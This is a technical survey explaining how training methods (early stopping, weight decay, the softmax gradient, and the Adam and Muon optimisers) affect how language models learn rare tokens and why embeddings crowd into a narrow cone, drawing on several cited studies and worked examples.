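Bao, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Token-level Fitting Issues of Seq2seq Models*, tested directly for underfitting and overfitting. They trained a standard English–German transformer on 236,287 sentence pairs and repeated the training with 40 random seeds. They used early stopping, which selects the epoch (one pass through the data) with the best overall result on held-out text. They then checked the epochs before and after that one to find where each group of tokens fit best. A group was overfitted if its best epoch came before the stopping point and underfitted if it came after. They also measured how much accuracy each group would gain if training stopped at its own best epoch.

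They divided the tokens into three frequency bands, each making up a third of the training text. On average, accuracy peaked 3.7 epochs before the stopping point for high-frequency tokens and 5.8 epochs after it for low-frequency tokens. In this system, then, frequent tokens were overfitted and rare tokens underfitted, but the underfitting had the larger effect. Stopping at each band's best epoch would have raised accuracy by 0.05 percentage points on high-frequency tokens, 0.23 on medium-frequency ones and 0.73 on low-frequency ones.

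Some split of this kind is almost inevitable, because at the epoch where the average loss is lowest, if one group's loss is still falling, another's must be rising. The size of the gains from letting each band train to its best epoch is more informative, and it is small. The model predicted 45.6% of low-frequency tokens correctly and at least 63.9% of high-frequency ones, so these gains would have closed at most about 4% of the gap. Most of the gap must come from something other than the stopping time.

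Part of speech also mattered. Function words such as articles and prepositions were the most overfitted, and nouns the most underfitted. Even among high-frequency tokens, nouns and adjectives tended to underfit, while among low-frequency tokens, punctuation and other symbols tended to overfit. A token's dependence on distant context predicted its best epoch better than its frequency did. Bao and colleagues measured this dependence by comparing a decoder that saw the whole translation so far with one that saw only the previous token. Tokens on which the two decoders nearly agreed peaked 8.2 epochs after the stopping point, and those on which they differed most peaked 2.7 epochs before it.

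The frequency pattern also appeared in German–English translation and in a larger model. In a separate test on parliamentary proceedings, doubling the training data from 250,000 to 500,000 sentence pairs cut the possible gains by about a quarter. When Bao and colleagues fine-tuned mBART25, a large pretrained model, high-frequency tokens still peaked 1.5 epochs early, but the other two frequency bands showed no significant offset. Pretraining had apparently removed most of the underfitting and left mild overfitting.

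Overfitting on frequent tokens is much less likely during pretraining. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) evaluated five training runs on a million unseen tokens. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, reached a lower loss on them and were less likely to "forget" them later. If models routinely overfitted frequent tokens, held-out loss on those tokens would rise again. Large models are also often trained on each text only once, so every batch is new. Overfitting is more likely when data is repeated, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes 96 passes over a billion tokens as prone to it. Overfitting on frequent tokens is therefore most plausible with small datasets and in fine-tuning.

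### Weight decay

Weight decay is a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every training step. This could put rare tokens at a disadvantage because the large updates that build up a token's embedding come only when the token occurs.

Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, measured the size of input embeddings under weight decay in small networks trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. In theory, a weight that receives noisy updates at every step settles at a typical size of $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. The embeddings of frequent tokens settled at 96% to 99% of that size, those of intermediate tokens at 69% and those of rare tokens at 36%. The embeddings of tokens that never occurred shrank to zero. A smaller embedding isn't necessarily worse, however.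 Decaying the embeddings also raised the average loss by 0.04 to 0.06, but that figure combines rare and frequent tokens.

Pinto and colleagues measured loss by token frequency in two sizes of Apple's OpenELM (270 million and 3 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2 (0.5 and 1.5 billion), which they trained on film reviews with five seeds and weight decay settings from 0 to 2. Alongside the ordinary average loss, they computed a token-balanced loss, which averages the loss over each vocabulary token's occurrences and then averages those results with equal weight for every token.

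| Weight decay | Average training loss | Token-balanced training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Between the lowest and highest settings in the table, the average loss rose by a third, while the token-balanced loss more than doubled. Pinto and colleagues also compared the two ends of the vocabulary. The loss rose markedly for tokens that occur one to three times, and hardly changed for those that occur 19,683 to 59,049 times. (That top group contains only three tokens, "the" and punctuation marks among them.)

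These losses were measured on the training text, which the models had nearly memorised. Even at a decay of 1.0, they predicted about 98.7% of tokens correctly. A low training loss on a token that occurs once means that the model has memorised one passage, which weight decay is partly meant to discourage. The results show that decay weakens the fit to rare tokens, but not that it worsens predictions on new text. The study's only held-out evidence comes from image classification, with 91 to 5,000 training images per class. The rarer classes had lower test accuracy, and stronger decay widened the gap.

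Pinto and colleagues support their findings with a simplified model in which the hidden states are free parameters instead of the output of a network. With $N$ training positions, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and decay strengths $\lambda_W$ for the output embeddings and $\lambda_H$ for the hidden states, the best solution ignores any token whose number of occurrences $n_k$ satisfies

$$n_k \le \lambda_W \lambda_H N^2 \,\frac{V-1}{V}.$$

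Doubling both strengths quadruples the cut-off. The result requires a hidden state with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Real models have far fewer dimensions than that. OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter version, for example, has 2,048. The formula explains why decay would affect rare tokens first, but it can't predict which tokens a real model will learn poorly.

Weight decay can also weaken the fit to rare tokens without lowering their overall probability. It pulls logits towards one another, which can shift some probability from frequent tokens to rare ones while making it harder for the model to single out a rare token in the right context. In the artificial-text experiment, adding a weight decay of 0.1 to the Adam optimiser raised the typical probability of rare tokens from 7% to 11% of what their frequency warranted.

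Developers who choose the weight decay setting by average loss could easily miss worse performance on rare tokens. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found the lowest average validation loss at settings of 0.5 to 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, well above the usual 0.1. These settings cannot be compared directly with those in Pinto and colleagues' film-review experiments, because AdamW, the usual optimiser, multiplies the decay by the learning rate. At the peak learning rate, a decay of 1.0 in those experiments removed 0.005% of each weight per step, about as much as a decay of 0.1 does in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

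## How the softmax gradient pushes rare-token embeddings together

At nearly every position in the training text, the gradient update moves the output embeddings of rare tokens away from the hidden state, all in nearly the same way. Many researchers see this as a cause of representation degeneration, in which token embeddings crowd into a narrow cone during training.

### Pulls and pushes

At each position, the slope of the loss for the output embedding $w_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)h$, where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent therefore changes the embedding over a stretch of text by

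$$\Delta w_i = \eta\left(\sum_{n:\, i \text{ correct}} \left(1 - p_i^{(n)}\right) h_n \;-\; \sum_{n:\, i \text{ wrong}} p_i^{(n)} h_n\right).$$

Each gradient update moves a token's embedding towards the hidden state at positions where the token is correct, with a weight close to 1 if the model did not expect it. The update also pushes the embedding away from the hidden state at every position where the token is wrong, though usually with a tiny weight.

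In the Zipf example with 50,000 tokens, the model gives every token a probability of 1/50,000 at the start of training. The table shows the weights summed over a million positions, assuming the model does not change.

| Rank of the token | Total weight of the pulls | Total weight of the pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87,700 | 18 |
| 100 | 877 | 20 |
| 4,400 | 20 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 1.75 | 20 |

The pushes outweigh the pulls for every token beyond about rank 4,400, or 91% of the vocabulary. The rarest token's pulls are also far apart. With 25,000 positions per training batch, 96% of batches do not contain that token and only push its embedding away.

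The pushes on different rare tokens are almost identical, because they come from nearly the same hidden states with nearly the same weights. Adding the same vector to two embeddings makes them more alike. For example, if two perpendicular embeddings each have length 1, adding a vector of length $s$ that is perpendicular to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to $s^2/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.5 for $s = 1$ and 0.9 for $s = 3$.

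This one-sided phase ends because the pushes weaken as the token's probability falls, and they balance the pulls once its average probability equals its frequency. For the rarest token, the probability has to fall from 20 in a million to 1.75 in a million. In a model without output biases, the embedding has to produce that drop by pointing against whatever the hidden states have in common, and the embeddings of other rare tokens need nearly the same component. Some of the crowding therefore just encodes which tokens are rare.

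### The narrow cone and tokens that never occur

Gao, He and colleagues first described the problem in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019). They trained a standard English–German transformer with tied embeddings on 4.5 million sentence pairs and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The embeddings formed a narrow cone on one side of the origin, and nearly every pair had a positive cosine similarity. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method of learning word vectors, spread out around the origin. So did the output vectors of a small handwritten-digit classifier, but it has only ten classes, none of them rare.

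Their theory starts with a token that never occurs in the training text, so that its embedding $w$ receives only pushes. If everything else in the model stays fixed, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln\left(e^{h_i \cdot w} + C_i\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of positions and $C_i$ collects the other tokens' exponentiated logits. Suppose some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Moving $w$ along $v$ then lowers every term, however far it has already gone. The loss has no finite minimum, and the embedding can escape to infinity.

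Gao and colleagues proved that an escape direction $v$, for which $v \cdot h_i$ is negative for every hidden state $h_i$, exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states excludes the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the hidden states, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. If it contains the origin, some weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$ is zero, so its dot product with $v$ is also zero, which is impossible if every $v \cdot h_i$ is negative. If the hull excludes the origin, some plane through the origin has all the hidden states on one side, and the direction perpendicular to the plane, pointing to the other side, is an escape direction.

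If the hidden states are $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, -0.2)$, all their weighted averages have a first coordinate of 1, so the hull does not contain the origin, and $(-1, 0)$ is an escape direction. Adding a third hidden state at $(-1, 0)$ would bring the origin into the hull and leave no escape direction.

The condition nearly always holds if the model applies layer normalisation just before the output layer. This operation rescales the entries of each hidden state to a vector $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies entry $j$ by a learned number $g_j$ and adds another, $b_j$. Since the entries of $x$ sum to zero,

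$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j} = \sum_j \left(x_j + \frac{b_j}{g_j}\right) = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{g_j},$$

which is the same number for every hidden state. Training is very unlikely to make it exactly zero. The vector with entries $1/g_j$, or its negative, is therefore an escape direction. Moving an embedding along it lowers the token's logit equally in every context, just as an output bias would, so an escape direction is not in itself a defect. Llama and many other recent models use a simpler normalisation that neither subtracts the mean nor adds $b_j$, so this argument does not cover them.

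The theorem also does not explain why the cone is narrow. In the example with two hidden states, the escape directions span 157 degrees, so two absent tokens could move in nearly opposite directions. They end up close together because the same hidden states push both during training.

### From absent tokens to rare ones

To extend the argument to rare tokens, Gao and colleagues divided the training sentences into those without the token and those with it. In the first set, the token behaves like one that never occurs. If the second set makes up a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sentences, the loss as a function of the token's embedding is

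$$L(w) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{without}}(w) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{with}}(w).$$

The theorem assumes that $L_{\text{without}}$ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\alpha$ in every direction. It also assumes that $L_{\text{with}}$ never curves downwards faster than a rate $\beta$ and that its absolute value stays below a bound $K$. If $\varepsilon < \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, the best embedding for the whole loss, $w^*_\varepsilon$, lies close to the best embedding for the sentences without the token, $w^*$:

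$$\lVert w^* - w^*_\varepsilon \rVert^2 \le \frac{4\varepsilon K}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, a hundredfold drop in frequency cuts the maximum distance to about a tenth. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same set of sentences, so their best embeddings should be close to each other.

These assumptions are hard to satisfy. A strongly convex function always has a finite minimum, but the loss for an absent token has none if an escape direction exists, so the theorem needs an addition such as a penalty on the length of the embedding. Without a penalty, the curvature of $L_{\text{without}}$ is roughly proportional to the probability the model gives the token. A rarer token then has a smaller $\alpha$ as well as a smaller $\varepsilon$, so the theorem's bound need not get tighter. The bound $K$ can hold only within a limited region, because $L_{\text{with}}$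 grows without limit as the embedding moves away from the hidden states for which the token is the correct next one. The theorem also keeps the rest of the network fixed, but in real training the hidden states change along with the embeddings. The result makes it plausible that rare tokens crowd together, but it cannot predict how close they will get.

### Measuring isotropy

Many studies measure how evenly embeddings spread over all directions with the quantity

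$$I(W) = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{V} e^{c \cdot w_i},$$

where $W$ is the matrix of embeddings, with one row per token, and $c$ runs over the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$, each of length 1. If the embeddings spread evenly, $Z$ is about the same in every direction and $I(W)$ is close to 1. If they lean to one side, it is closer to 0.

In practice, the isotropy $I(W)$ mostly measures how far the whole vocabulary has shifted from the origin. If all embeddings share a shift of length $m$ and are otherwise small, $I(W)$ is about $e^{-m}$. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports isotropy and the length of the mean embedding, which approximates $m$, for 13 combinations of model and dataset size. The models have 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters and were trained with the ordinary Adam optimiser. The formula matches all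 13 isotropy values to within 0.05. In one case the mean embedding had a length of 0.84, and the predicted and measured isotropy were both 0.43.

Shifting every output embedding by the same vector $u$ adds $u \cdot h$ to every logit, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. With weight tying, the shift also changes the input embeddings, so it could do some harm there. Whether a narrow cone leaves the model too little room to separate tokens, as Gao and colleagues argued, depends on how the embeddings spread around their mean. Daniel Biś and colleagues found in 2021 that this spread is almost perfectly even, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out.

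### Freezing the rare embeddings

Yu and colleagues argued that shifts in the rare tokens' embeddings cause the other tokens' embeddings to shift too. As part of their evidence, they froze the embeddings of the rarest 20% of the vocabulary in the 42-million-parameter model described earlier, which raised $I(W)$ from 0.29 to 0.74. By the formula above, the common shift shrank from about 1.2 to 0.3.

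Freezing the rare embeddings explains only part of the change. If rare and other tokens shifted equally far in the original model, keeping the rare embeddings near the origin while the others shifted as before would have raised $I(W)$ only to between 0.34 and 0.43. The more frequent tokens must therefore have shifted less as well.

An earlier version of the paper, *Rare Words Degenerate All Words*, froze the embeddings of rare tokens for the first 8,000 training steps and then unfroze them. It counted a token as rare if it made up less than a millionth of the text. The dot products between the embeddings of more frequent tokens rose steeply after the rare embeddings were unfrozen.

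These experiments are good evidence that training the rare embeddings shifts the others in small models, but they do not show that the shift makes the others worse. Freezing the rare embeddings more than doubled the isotropy of the 42-million-parameter model, yet overall perplexity hardly changed, and perplexity on rare tokens nearly quadrupled because their embeddings could not be updated. A translation experiment in the earlier version gives more support to the claim of harm. Freezing the rare embeddings for the whole of training reduced the average cosine similarity between tokens from 0.53 to 0.02, and the BLEU score rose from 27.3 to 28.0. The later version's title, "Rare tokens degenerate all tokens", still goes further than the language-model results do.

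Yu and colleagues also asked which of the forces on a rare embedding matters most, and split its gradient into three parts:

- (a) the pull at positions where the token is correct;
- (b) the push at positions where the correct token is not rare;
- (c) the push at positions where the correct token is another rare one.

In the Zipf example, the rarest 20% of tokens make up 2% of the text. If these tokens count as rare, the totals for the rarest token over a million positions at the start of training are 19.6 for part (b), but only 1.75 for part (a) and 0.4 for part (c).

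They therefore trained the rare embeddings with part (b) switched off, either alone or together with part (c). Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with part (b) active as without it. They concluded that part (b) was the main cause of the problem and built a remedy that weakens this part.

A large fall in rare-token perplexity is to be expected here, though, because part (b) also trains the model not to predict rare tokens in the wrong place. A model could cut its perplexity on rare tokens to a tenth by making them ten times as probable in every context, without learning anything about where they belong. If rare tokens initially had 0.1% of the total probability, this would raise the perplexity on all other tokens by only about 1%. The result shows that part (b) keeps the probability of rare tokens low, but it does not prove that their embeddings have improved.

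### Why the pushes cannot shift the whole vocabulary

The pull-and-push account has a gap, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk pointed out. Each push is proportional to the token's predicted probability, and at every position the gradients of all the output embeddings add up to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{V} (p_i - y_i)\,h = (1 - 1)\,h = 0.$$

The pull on the correct token's embedding exactly balances the combined pushes on all the others. Under plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, the output layer's gradient therefore never moves the mean embedding, so the vocabulary as a whole cannot drift away from the origin even though individual tokens move.

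In the Zipf example, the 4,400 most frequent tokens start with a net pull towards the average hidden state, and the other 45,600 start with a net push away from it. The total pull equals the total push, so the rarer tokens move on average only about a tenth as far along that direction as the frequent ones. Rare tokens would therefore form a dense group slightly to one side of the origin, with frequent tokens farther out on the other side. This explains why rare tokens resemble one another, but it does not produce the single cone that Gao and colleagues observed.

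Their translation models and those of Yu and colleagues used Adam, which enlarges the updates of rare tokens so that the pulls and pushes no longer cancel. The derivation by Yu and colleagues nevertheless approximates training as plain gradient descent, under which the output layer could not have caused the common shift they measured. (With weight tying, the gradients from the input side do not have to cancel, so they could also move the mean.)

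Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested the argument on 125-million-parameter models by training the embeddings with gradient descent and momentum. Isotropy was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.10 to 0.31 under Adam, so the softmax gradient alone was not enough to produce the cone. The test losses of the two sets of models differed by at most 0.03, further evidence that the common shift does little harm to average predictions.

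### How embeddings move later in training

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tracked the embeddings of individual tokens in larger models, using saved checkpoints of Pythia (160 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million and 1.7 billion). They skipped the start of training, averaged each token's embedding over the remaining checkpoints, and measured how far the embedding strayed from that average. This distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so rare tokens tended to move more than frequent ones.

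The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, a multilingual model that learns by filling in masked tokens. The correlation was −0.2 in the 210-million-parameter version and 0.1 in the 610-million-parameter one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the different training task or the training data, which balances the languages and so may make the most frequent tokens less dominant.

In Pythia and SmolLM2, the embeddings of rare tokens moved more than those of frequent tokens. Plain gradient descent would tend to move them less, because it gives rare tokens small updates, so the larger movements fit an optimiser that enlarges those updates. However, they are only indirect evidence about the pushes from the softmax, because the study tracked input embeddings. Pythia does not use weight tying, so the gradient on its output embeddings does not update its input embeddings. SmolLM2 uses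 weight tying, so the same vectors receive updates as both input and output embeddings.

Bernas and colleagues also identified the few main directions of each token's path and compared how much of each step lay along them with how much lay along randomly chosen directions. In the earlier part of training, the ratio in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model was 59 for "the" but only 1.9 for "Dual", which occurs about twice in a million tokens. A ratio above 1 is expected because the main directions came from the same path as the steps, but the difference between the tokens shows that the frequent one kept much more closely to a few directions than the rare one did.

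The contrast was less regular in OLMo-1B, where the ratio was 15 for the rare token "robust" and 5 for the much more common "but". A steady push in one direction should give rare tokens a high ratio, but in Pythia their ratio was low. This does not rule out such a push at the very start of training, because even the earlier checkpoints in this comparison come from much later.

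## How the optimiser treats rare tokens

The optimiser turns each weight's gradient into a change in that weight. Most language models are trained with Adam or AdamW, a variant that adds weight decay. Both enlarge the updates to weights whose gradients are usually small, such as those in a rare token's output embedding. As a result, the model learns rare tokens much faster, but the same rescaling shifts the embeddings of the whole vocabulary and can leave rare tokens with less probability than their frequency warrants.

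### Gradient descent, sign descent and Adam

Gradient descent changes a weight $\theta$ in proportion to its gradient $g$, with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g.$$

Sign descent ignores the size of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \operatorname{sign}(g).$$

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

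$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

The standard version also corrects both averages during the first steps. The second-moment estimate $v$ averages over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, which is 20 steps for $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 1,000 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

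If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another a steady gradient of 0.0001, gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. Under Adam, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 for both, so both move by the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, as they would under sign descent. Theorists therefore often study sign descent as a simplified Adam.

### Why rare tokens learn slowly under gradient descent

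Kunstner and colleagues explain the difference with a toy problem. Each token $k$ has a single weight $w_k$, which starts at 1 and should end at 0. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w_k^2$, and it counts towards the total in proportion to the token's frequency $\pi_k$. The gradient is then $\pi_k w_k$, and after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weight is

$$w_k = (1 - \eta\pi_k)^t.$$

All tokens share one learning rate, and the most common token limits it. If $\eta$ goes far above $1/\pi_1$, that token's weight overshoots and training becomes unstable. In the Zipf example with 50,000 tokens, $1/\pi_1$ is 11.4. The table shows how many steps it takes to halve each weight at that rate, and how many it takes with sign descent at a learning rate of 0.01.

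| Rank of the token | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 69 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 50 |
| 50,000 | 34,657 | 50 |

Sign descent treats all tokens alike because the sign of $\pi_k w_k$ does not depend on $\pi_k$. Near the end of training, however, each weight keeps jumping back and forth across zero unless the learning rate shrinks.

Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, on WikiText-103 and sorted the vocabulary by frequency into ten groups, each making up about 10% of the text. If the tokens followed Zipf's law exactly, the rarest group would contain about two thirds of the vocabulary. Gradient descent with random batches lowered the loss on frequent tokens but made little or no progress on rare ones. After 15,000 steps, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. Adam lowered the loss on all ten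 groups. It also lowered the loss on rare tokens in held-out text faster than gradient descent did, so it was not just memorising the training data.

This comparison alone does not prove that frequency is the cause, since rare words differ from common ones in other ways. Kunstner and colleagues therefore created an imbalance in a task where they could control everything else. They started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images for each of ten classes. They then copied images and added one of 1,024 barcodes to a corner, which gave 10,240 new classes with five images each. The new classes made up half of the combined data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on them, while Adam improved on both halves.

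The difficulty came from mixing rare classes with frequent ones, not from the barcodes themselves or the number of classes. When Kunstner and colleagues trained the same network on the barcoded images alone, where all 10,240 classes are equally common, both optimisers reached a negligible error within 200 steps. Random sampling did not cause the difficulty either, because these experiments computed every gradient from the whole dataset.

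Imbalance slows gradient descent only if the examples interfere with one another. In a linear model whose input vectors were nearly perpendicular, gradient descent learned rare classes about as fast as common ones. A language model's hidden states are far from perpendicular because they share a large common component. Given enough time, gradient descent still learns the rare classes. In one small linear problem, the loss on the rarest classes rose at first and fell below its starting value only after 1,000 steps, but by 10,000 steps the loss was low for every class.

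If frequency is the problem, giving rare classes more weight in the loss should help gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues tried this on four tasks: two image tasks, a linear model, and a small transformer trained on newspaper text. Weighting each class by $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's relative frequency, sped up training on all four. The full correction, $1/\pi_k$, was sometimes better still, but it did worse on the newspaper text and one of the image tasks because it changes the objective too much. Adding the weights to Adam brought no improvement over Adam alone, apparently because Adam had already removed the slowness the weights were meant to correct.

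Gradient descent needs more steps as the vocabulary grows. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) analysed a simple model that predicts the next token from the current one alone, using a squared loss. For a vocabulary of $d$ tokens that follows Zipf's law, the number of gradient descent steps needed to cut the excess loss to a fraction $r$ of its starting value grows roughly as $d^{\,1-r}$. For sign descent, it grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Enlarging the vocabulary from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens would therefore multiply the steps needed to reach $r = 0.1$ by about 8 under gradient descent and by about 3 under sign descent. Both predictions fitted word pairs from OpenWebText well. However, the advantage of sign descent depends on the heavy tail of Zipf's law. If the frequency of the $k$-th most common token fell as $1/k^2$, gradient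 descent could reduce the loss without learning most of the vocabulary, and sign descent would scale worse than gradient descent.

### Whether Muon learns rare items better than Adam

Adam rescales each weight separately. This suits the output layer, where each row of the matrix belongs to one token, but in the middle of the network no row belongs to a single word or fact. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole weight matrix at once. It breaks the running average of the gradient into components,

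$$M = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors $v_i$, and $s_i$ is the strength of each component. Muon then sets every strength to 1. A pattern that occurs often in the text tends to produce a strong component and a rare pattern a weak one, so this should help the network learn both at a similar speed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared optimisers by training a 160-million-parameter model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. Some people appeared in the training data far more often than others, following a power law. The model was tested with questions about details such as their birthdays and employers. Muon and Adam both reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On the rarest people, Muon learned faster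 and more evenly than Adam, and gradient descent with momentum did worst.

Muon's advantage over Adam came mostly from its use in the feed-forward layers and in the attention matrices that carry content (the value and output matrices). When Wang and colleagues trained the model on web text, its validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for those layers and matrices gave a loss of 3.59, while using it only for the matrices that determine where the model attends gave 3.89. Earlier research had identified the feed-forward and content matrices as the places where transformers store facts.

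Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, found a similar advantage in image classification when common classes had 20 times as many training images as rare ones. Muon was more accurate on the rare classes than momentum versions of sign descent and normalised gradient descent, especially early in training. In their linear model, gradient descent and a simplified Muon eventually reached the same solution, so the benefit there was speed.

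Other theoretical work is less favourable to sign descent than that of Kunstner and colleagues. In a one-layer model of stored facts, Wang and colleagues proved that a simplified Muon learns frequent and rare facts almost equally well. Sign descent does so only if the vectors for different facts use separate coordinates. Kunstner and colleagues' mathematical example met this condition by giving every class its own coordinate. When the vectors overlap, sign descent can learn some facts much better than others. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also found that plain sign descent missed low-frequency items in a simulation with 100 of them, while Muon learned them more evenly.

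*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It trained a 9-million-parameter model on artificial data with adjustable imbalance. As the imbalance grew, a measure of the curvature of the loss during training rose from 1.63 to 2.38 under Adam and from 1.00 to 1.25 under Muon. High curvature limits how large a step an optimiser can safely take, but the measure does not separate rare items from common ones.

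These experiments concern rare facts and rare image classes more than rare tokens. A rare fact, such as the name of a little-known person's employer, may consist entirely of common tokens. Researchers also usually train the embeddings and the output layer with Adam rather than Muon, as Wang and colleagues did, so Muon does not change how the output layer treats rare tokens. How imbalance shows up inside the network is still unsettled. Kunstner hypothesises in *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law* that the gradients there form clusters of unequal size.

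### How Adam shifts the whole vocabulary

Plain gradient descent cannot move the mean output embedding, because the gradients of all the output embeddings sum to zero. Adam can move it, because it scales each token's update differently. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the second-moment estimates of embeddings during training and found them roughly proportional to token frequency. Since Adam divides each update by the square root of this estimate, a token 10,000 times as rare as another has an effective learning rate about 100 times as high.

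Suppose a frequent token has a gradient of −0.02 in one coordinate of its embedding, and two rare tokens have gradients of +0.01 each in the same coordinate. Gradient descent raises the frequent token's coordinate by $0.02\eta$ and lowers the other two by $0.01\eta$ each, so the mean does not change. If Adam makes the rare tokens' updates ten times as large, their coordinates fall by $0.1\eta$ each, and the mean falls by $0.06\eta$. Early in training, most rare tokens receive a net push away from the average hidden state. Adam enlarges these pushes, which moves the whole vocabulary in that direction and produces the cone of embeddings.

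Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk proposed Coupled Adam, a modified optimiser that replaces each token's second-moment estimate with the average over the vocabulary. Every token then has the same effective learning rate, and the updates from the output layer sum to zero again. The rest of the network still uses ordinary Adam.

The table compares the two optimisers, with the value for ordinary Adam first in each pair. Word similarity is the correlation between human ratings of how similar two words are and the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The scores are averaged over four sets of word pairs and multiplied by 100.

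| Parameters | Training tokens | Test loss | Isotropy | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 3.03 / 2.97 | 0.10 / 0.83 | 5 / 57 |
| 355 million | 20 billion | 2.79 / 2.75 | 0.25 / 0.95 | 5 / 57 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 2.68 / 2.65 | 0.28 / 0.94 | 3 / 58 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.433 / 2.448 | 0.50 / 0.96 | 53 / 66 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 2.278 / 2.277 | 0.40 / 0.82 | 52 / 67 |
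| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 2.257 / 2.273 | 0.51 / 0.86 | 55 / 66 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 2.131 / 2.129 | 0.34 / 0.65 | 54 / 67 |

Coupled Adam improved isotropy and word similarity in every case, but its effect on the loss is less clear. For the three smaller models, the loss fell by 0.03 to 0.06, averaged over three runs each. For the two larger models, it rose slightly with the shorter training and was practically unchanged with the longer training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk conclude that Coupled Adam lowers the loss when there is enough data, but for the larger models the advantage is only 0.001 to 0.002, from one run per setting. They attribute the worse results of the shorter runs to larger batches, which left fewer training steps for the same amount of text. They do not report loss by token frequency, so we cannot tell whether rare tokens gained or lost.

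Some shift remained under Coupled Adam, especially in the 2.6-billion-parameter model. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause.

### Why a common shift changes no prediction

A common shift $u$ of the output embeddings adds the same amount, $c = u \cdot h$, to every logit, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i.$$

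The shift also doesn't affect how the rest of the network learns. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is $\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,w_i$. Replacing each $w_i$ with $w_i + u$ adds $u\sum_i (p_i - y_i)$, which is zero because the probabilities and the targets both sum to one. With exact arithmetic, a model with untied embeddings and no weight decay would therefore make the same predictions throughout training whether or not the vocabulary drifts.

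Computers round numbers, and a large shift can produce logits so large that the rounding matters. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give the example of eleven tokens, one with a logit of 128.5 and ten with a logit of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142. The 16-bit number format common in training can represent only whole numbers in this range, so 128.5 becomes 128 and the probability falls to 0.091. Such errors can make training break down.

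One remedy is to centre the output embeddings by subtracting their mean from each of them after every training step. It was tested on models with 16 to 221 million parameters, each trained on 13.1 billion tokens at seven learning rates. Without any safeguard, training broke down at the highest rates. Centring largely prevented this and was about as effective as capping the logits, which Google's Gemma 2 does. It also worked better than z-loss, a widely used penalty on large logits. The results were similar with and without weight tying.

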